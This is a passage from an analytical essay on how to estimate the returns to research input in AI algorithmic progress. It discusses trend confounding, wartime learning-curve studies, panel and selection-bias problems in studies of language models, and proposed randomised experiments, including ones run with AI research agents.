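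The derivation assumes that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency follows the Jones law with experiment compute as its only input. On a balanced growth path, efficiency growth is then proportional to compute growth. When compute growth slows, efficiency growth slows too, and so does growth in the time horizon.

The same trends fit a model in which algorithms improve at a fixed rate regardless of compute. Whitfill and colleagues note that compute and the time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate, about 1.2 a year in logarithms, and they estimate that efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, or 1.25. If compute growth halved and efficiency growth stayed at 1.25, growth in the time horizon would fall by only about a quarter:

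$$\frac{0.6 + 1.25}{1.2 + 1.25} = 0.76$$

Their forecast that systems will reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029 therefore depends heavily on an assumption that cannot be tested against the historical trends.

They do test another part of the model. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a single slope relating the time horizon to compute accounts for 91% of the variation left after allowing for each family and benchmark. Comparing models within a family removes the calendar trend, as in the work of Ho, Denain and colleagues. The 30 data points amount to fewer than 30 independent observations, because they come from a handful of models scored on several benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive, partly because the relationship seems to level off at the top. The test also covers only the effect of training compute once the algorithms are fixed,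 so it remains an assumption that more experiments produce better algorithms.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses series of only 9 to 26 observations and takes the key exponent in its model from cost shares. The usual justification, which Cunningham and colleagues also use, is that a firm minimising its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's effect on output. If a laboratory spends 40% of its research budget on staff, a 1% increase in staff should raise total research effort by 0.4%.

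Using cost shares avoids the trend problem because it doesn't rely on changes over time. But cost shares reflect what a firm believes about its inputs, and they give only the weight of one input relative to another. A laboratory could split its budget perfectly between staff and compute even if neither did much to speed up progress.

### The checks applied

| Estimate | Data | Method | Other trends separated? | Error checks | What would have counted against an effect of research input? |
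|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, four fields: $r$ of 1.1 to 3.5 | 4 to 21 years, one growth rate each | Law of motion with priors | No | Impossible with one observation | Nothing, because $\lambda$ must be positive |
| Eth and Davidson: 0.5 to 2 | Mostly the same growth rates | Ratios and judgement | By a rough discount for hardware | None | Nothing |
| Davidson and Houlden: 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | One growth rate, 2012–2022 | Five adjustments to a ratio | By judgement | None | Nothing |
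| Cunningham and colleagues: 1 | Average growth rates from different periods | Ratio | No | None | Nothing |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, pooled: efficiency grows 3.5× | All models with known compute | Levels | No | None for this regression | No test, since research input is not in the model |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by family: 4× to 20× | Three families of four models | Levels within families | Yes, when estimating $k$ | None for this regression | No test, for the same reason |
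| Whitfill and colleagues: time horizon proportional to compute | Two trends, 2018–2025, and 30 points from two families | Ratio, plus levels within families | Only within families | Fit within families | Nothing, for the effect of experiments on algorithms |

The error-check column has blanks because the ratios are calculated from average growth rates, which leave no residuals to examine. The last column shows a more serious problem. In most rows, the effect of research is an assumption that no data could have overturned.

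### Assuming the effect and measuring its size

The natural defence of these estimates is that theory and evidence from other industries already show that research causes progress, so the ten years of AI data only have to supply the size of the effect. Eth and Davidson make this case in an appendix. Researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, and if the difficulty of problems varies over many orders of magnitude, steady progress requires exponentially growing effort. Costs in aerospace, shipbuilding and construction have fallen by a regular percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Economic growth also stayed roughly steady through the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially, as the Jones law predicts.

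This reasoning is legitimate. It is hard to believe that algorithms would have improved as they did with nobody working on them, and an analyst who insisted on proving $\lambda > 0$ from ten observations could almost never say anything about AI. Erdil and colleagues likewise say that good independent reasons for a positive $\lambda$ can go into the prior.

The evidence from other industries is weaker than it looks, though, because much of it has the same flaw. Cumulative production usually rises so smoothly that it predicts costs only slightly better than the date does, and the US productivity data were not enough to establish that researchers mattered. Eth and Davidson concede that the relationship they rely on could be "an artifact".

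Even a certain causal link would not be enough to turn a growth ratio into $r$, because the ratio also leaves no room for independent growth in efficiency. If a share $s$ of efficiency growth would have happened without growth in the measured input, then

$$r = (1 - s)\,\frac{g_A}{g_I}$$

For computer vision, with a growth ratio of 1.45, $r$ is above 1 only if $s$ is below 31%. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research input triples, that limit rises to 52%. At Cunningham and colleagues' ratio of 1, any independent growth puts $r$ below 1. None of these studies measures $s$, and theory gives little idea of its size.

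## Find variation that a common trend cannot produce

To measure $s$, the share of efficiency growth that would have happened anyway, a researcher needs variation in research input that a shared trend would not produce. Input has to depart from its own trend for a while, or differ between laboratories, fields or countries at the same date. The ten-year example has almost none of this variation, since it covers a single unit whose input barely departs from its trend.

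### Wartime orders

Economists who study production costs have the same problem. An experience curve (or learning curve) relates a product's unit cost to the total number of units made so far, which usually rises almost steadily over time.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use a simple model by the economist William Nordhaus to explain how badly this can mislead. Unit cost $c$ depends on cumulative production $Z$ and on time, while production $Q$ depends on cost, because cheaper products sell better:

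$$c = c_0 Z^{-b} e^{-at} \qquad Q = D_0\, c^{-\epsilon} e^{dt}$$

Here $b$ is the true effect of experience, $a$ is the rate at which costs would fall anyway, $\epsilon$ is the response of demand to price, and $d$ is the growth of demand for other reasons. With steady growth, the slope of log cost against log cumulative production is

$$-\frac{a + bd}{d + \epsilon a}$$

Suppose experience has no effect, so $b = 0$. If costs fall by 5% a year on their own, demand grows by 10% a year for other reasons, and $\epsilon$ is 1, the slope is $-0.05/0.15$, or about $-0.33$. Each doubling of cumulative production then appears to cut costs by 21%, close to the roughly 20% that Theodore Wright originally reported for aircraft in 1936. AI may have a similar loop, since efficiency gains attract money that pays for more research.

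During the Second World War, American military orders depended on what the armed forces needed and very little on price. They rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month in September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car fell throughout.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime data and regressed changes in cost on changes in experience, with an intercept for the time trend:

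| Data | Variation in experience not explained by time | Share of cost decline due to experience | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 monthly series | 35% | 67% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 products | 65% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices, seven categories | 27% | 46% | 54% |

In the labour data, adding the time trend moves the coefficient on experience only from −0.25 to −0.22, with a standard error of 0.02. In the ten-year example, adding the trend moved the slope from 2.05 to zero. The final version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes the contributions of experience and time as "roughly similar".

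The contract-price result is the weakest. Its coefficient on experience isn't significant once the regression includes the trend, and the effect disappears if each category has its own trend. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly figures on research spending by product, so the estimated effect of experience may include some of the effect of wartime research.

The time column is an estimate of $s$, which is missing from the AI studies. If $s$ were in the wartime range of 33% to 60%, the growth ratio of 1.45 for computer vision would imply an $r$ between 0.97 and 0.57. The independent trend was large in an industry where experience clearly mattered, which is a reason not to assume that $s$ is zero for algorithms, although there is no particular reason to expect them to resemble armoured cars.

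For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a sudden change in research input unrelated to how well research was going, such as one caused by an export restriction or a chip shortage. Its effect would still be hard to interpret, because the restriction or shortage would also shrink training runs, and some of the measured efficiency gains may depend on the size of those runs.

### What period effects remove

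A panel is a data set that follows several units, such as laboratories, over the same years. The standard regression for one is

$$y_{it} = a_i + d_t + b\,x_{it} + e_{it}$$

where $i$ is the laboratory and $t$ the year. The fixed effect $a_i$ absorbs any permanent advantage of one laboratory over another. The period effect $d_t$ absorbs everything that raises efficiency equally in all laboratories that year, whether it is better hardware, a published discovery or a flaw in the benchmark. Unlike the year number in the earlier regressions, it doesn't have to follow a straight line.

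Suppose the ten-year example describes one laboratory, and research input at a second laboratory grows by 0.2 a year instead of 0.4. If research drives efficiency with an $r$ of 2, efficiency at the first laboratory rises by 0.4 a year more than at the second. If efficiency rises by 0.8 a year everywhere for outside reasons, the efficiency gap between the laboratories stays the same. We couldn't distinguish these cases with data from the first laboratory alone, because its efficiency rises by 0.8 a year in both.

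Comparing two laboratories is still not enough, because the gap between their research inputs also rises steadily, as does the gap in anything else that the first laboratory expanded faster, such as its training runs. Ten years of this gap amount to little more than one comparison. More laboratories give better evidence, and the standard errors should be calculated with each laboratory, not each yearly value, as an independent unit.

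The larger problem is that ideas spread. Suppose efficiency depends on a laboratory's own research with a coefficient $p$, and on the average research of all laboratories, $\bar x_t$, with a coefficient $q$:

$$y_{it} = a_i + p\,x_{it} + q\,\bar x_t + e_{it}$$

The average is the same for everyone in a given year, so the period effects absorb it and the regression estimates only $p$. The return for the whole field is $p + q$. With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 1.5$, doubling everyone's research would quadruple efficiency, but the regression would estimate a return of only 0.5. If every laboratory adopted every discovery immediately, $p$ would be zero.

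This matters for AI because developers copy one another. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A panel needs this kind of variation, but the essay also considers whether such companies can keep up through talent and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. To the extent that they can, comparing developers understates what research contributes.

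### Compare whole fields

Ideas probably spread less between computer vision and linear programming than between two language-model laboratories. The growth rates that Erdil and colleagues collected for five kinds of software therefore allow a crude comparison, although they used each field separately:

| Field | Research input, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.64 | 0.92 |
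| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Stockfish | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| SAT solvers | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Linear programming | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Efficiency grew faster where research input grew faster. A line fitted to the five points has a slope of 1.24, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 2.0, and an intercept of 0.17. If efficiency had risen at the same rate everywhere, the slope would be about zero. Taken at face value, the intercept means efficiency would grow by 0.17 a year with no growth in research input, so $s$ would be 18% for computer vision.

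This is better evidence that research matters than any single growth ratio, but it is still weak. There are only five points, they cover different years, and the rate for SAT solvers was barely measured. The slope depends heavily on the two fields that use deep learning, where compute also grew quickly. Researchers may move into fields where progress is fast, which would make the slope positive even if the newcomers achieved nothing.

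### 809 language models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, had far more data. They used the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They regressed the log-odds of a model's score (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) on its training compute, with effects for three periods and for each of ten major developers. The other developers shared three effects according to size.

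A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Models from the last period did as well as first-period models that used 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so efficiency grew roughly 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the usual estimates. The design is better than a pooled regression on compute alone because it estimates the effect of compute by comparing models from the same period, rather than from the general rise in compute and performance. However, each period lasts nine months to a year, so some of the trend remains within it. Mertens and colleagues report that other choices of period give similar results.

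Their main finding, that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, partly reflects which models they could include. The best model in their first period is Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so they would have grown only 13-fold in the 19 months between the two releases. Most of the 5,000-fold increase therefore comes from comparing a mid-sized model with a very large one rather than from growth at the frontier.

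The developer effects are the "secret sauce". Relative to small developers, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute, and Microsoft gets about 60 times as much. The regression contains no measure of research input, so it can't show whether developers with more research staff have larger effects, and it can estimate only the numerator of $r$. The effects also include things other than research. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible sources, and a developer that trains a small model on a large model's outputs benefits from compute that doesn't appear in its own total.

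### Developers choose their compute

Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for period and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. This unexplained variation is a problem if it is related to how much compute each model got. It probably is, because laboratories test their algorithms on small runs before deciding how large a run to pay for.

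Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out the consequences for the influential 2024 estimate for language models. In a simplified version, a model's prediction error $L$ depends on the size of its training data set $D$ and on how well its algorithms use that data:

$$\ln L = c - \kappa\,(\ln D + g\,t + \varepsilon)$$

Here $g$ is the growth rate of efficiency, $\kappa$ measures the benefit of more data, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of a developer's algorithmic quality that the researcher can't observe. If developers with better algorithms also use larger data sets, the regression attributes the benefit of better algorithms to the data, so it overestimates $\kappa$ and underestimates $g$. If they use smaller data sets, because they can match their rivals without the extra data, both errors are reversed.

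In a large sample, the bias in $g$ is

$$-(g + g_D)\,\frac{C}{V + C}$$

where $g_D$ is the growth rate of data sets, $C$ is the covariance between $\ln D$ and $\varepsilon$, and $V$ is the variance of $\ln D$ around its trend. For a given $C$, the bias is worse when $V$ is small. So when data sets stay close to their trend, the estimate is not only imprecise but also more vulnerable to selection.

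Whitfill simulated this with the data-set sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The average estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data-set size and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The same true rate could therefore lead to growth ratios that differ by a factor of more than five. These figures depend on how much hidden quality varies, which Whitfill had to assume.

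Nobody knows the direction of the bias. Whitfill's only evidence is that experiments with fixed algorithms gave a $\kappa$ of about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated 0.04. The suggestion that true growth could be nine times slower is based on this gap. The 2024 study attributes the gap to its models being trained at a different scale, and Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass.

Period effects don't remove this bias, because the selection happens among models of the same date. Developer effects remove only the part of hidden quality that stays constant over time. A cross-section avoids the common trend, but then we have to explain why some developers used more compute than others.

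### Four laboratories, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a panel to estimate the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, between research staff and research compute. The panel has 27 yearly observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If $\sigma$ is above 1, AI researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, and an $r$ above 1 can produce accelerating progress. If $\sigma$ is below 1, compute becomes a bottleneck, and progress doesn't accelerate unless $\beta$ is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

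A laboratory that minimises its costs buys more compute per employee when wages $w$ rise relative to the price of compute $p$, and $\sigma$ determines how much more:

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p}$$

Here $K$ is research compute and $H$ is staff. This version gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, which adds the logarithm of training compute to the right-hand side. That version gives a $\sigma$ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18), so compute and staff look like near-perfect complements.

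The two results conflict because they come from different definitions of the price of research. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for staff. But models grew faster than compute prices fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Laboratories kept paying for experiments instead of switching to staff, which looks as though they need both.

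Both versions include firm effects but no year effects, so they mostly compare trends. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the growth of training compute over time explains much of the variation. Year effects would be hard to add because laboratories face similar compute prices at any given date. The remaining variation would come mainly from differences in wages, many of which Whitfill and Wu had to estimate from job postings and salary websites.

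A further problem with the second result is that training compute is on both sides of the equation. Research compute was unavailable for most years, so Whitfill and Wu set it to a third of training compute throughout. Subtracting the logarithm of training compute from both sides leaves a regression of staff numbers, with the sign reversed, on relative prices and training compute, and the estimate of $\sigma$ doesn't change. The −0.10 therefore contains no independent information about research compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed.

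Their checks don't settle the matter. An alternative measure of compute prices lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold. Using local wages as an instrument gives estimates of 2.77 and 0.13, but local wages probably follow a trend too, and a steadily rising instrument can't separate two other steadily rising series. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a more recent overview, still calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks "mixed".

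### Assign the input at random

Random assignment would solve the selection problem, because a laboratory's prospects could no longer influence how much input it gets. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued for such experiments in 2025, including one that gives researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising both labour and compute. They concede that this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

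The law of motion makes clear what a randomised budget would identify. If all teams start from the same algorithms, the term $A^{-\beta}$ is the same for each of them and drops out of the comparison:

$$\ln(\text{progress}_1) - \ln(\text{progress}_2) = \lambda\,(\ln I_1 - \ln I_2)$$

The experiment would therefore estimate $\lambda$, or only compute's part of it if only compute varied, but not $\beta$ or $r$. To estimate $\beta$, the experimenter would also have to vary the starting point, for example by giving some teams the algorithms of 2020 and others those of 2026. People given the 2020 algorithms would find it difficult to ignore what they already know about later ones.

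| Experiment | What it would identify | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Random compute budgets | Compute's part of $\lambda$ | $\beta$, and any benefit to other teams |
| Random labour and compute | $\lambda$, and whether the two substitute for each other | $\beta$, and any benefit to other teams |
| The same with AI agents | The same quantities for agents | Whether people respond the same way |
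| Survey of managers | What managers believe | Whether they are right |
| Old and new algorithms trained on old and new data | How much of the growth in $A$ comes from better data | The effect of research input |
| Small-scale discoveries tested in large runs | Whether progress requires large experiments | The size of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ |

Ho and Whitfill also proposed the last two experiments. They warn that testing discoveries at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

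The budgets would need to differ a lot. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.4, about the value for Stockfish, and the progress of teams with equal budgets typically varies by a factor of 2.7 (a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms). If half the teams received twice as much input as the rest, an 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 200 teams per group. With a tenfold difference, it would require about 19 per group.

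No published study appears to have randomised research budgets among human teams, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed field experiments inside laboratories as future work. The closest randomised study, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, gave professionals AI models that differed in training compute. Each year of progress in frontier models cut the time the professionals took on tasks by about 8%. This measures the benefit of using better models, not the research needed to produce them.

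Studies of AI agents are getting closer. METR (2026) compares the returns to spending on agents and on people, and finds that agents currently do better on small budgets and worse on large ones. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measures how much of their compute budget coding agents used. Across 312 runs, with the agent and its underlying model held fixed, the correlation between compute use and score was 0.55. But the agents chose how much compute to use, and an agent whose search is going well may keep going, as Stockfish's volunteers may.

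*RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, removes that choice over the total. The experimenter sets a budget, charges the agent for generating data, training and evaluation, and stops all work when the budget runs out. Varying the budget with everything else fixed would give an estimate of $\lambda$ for agents. Varying the starting algorithms too could give an estimate of $\beta$, provided the agents' training data didn't already contain the later discoveries.
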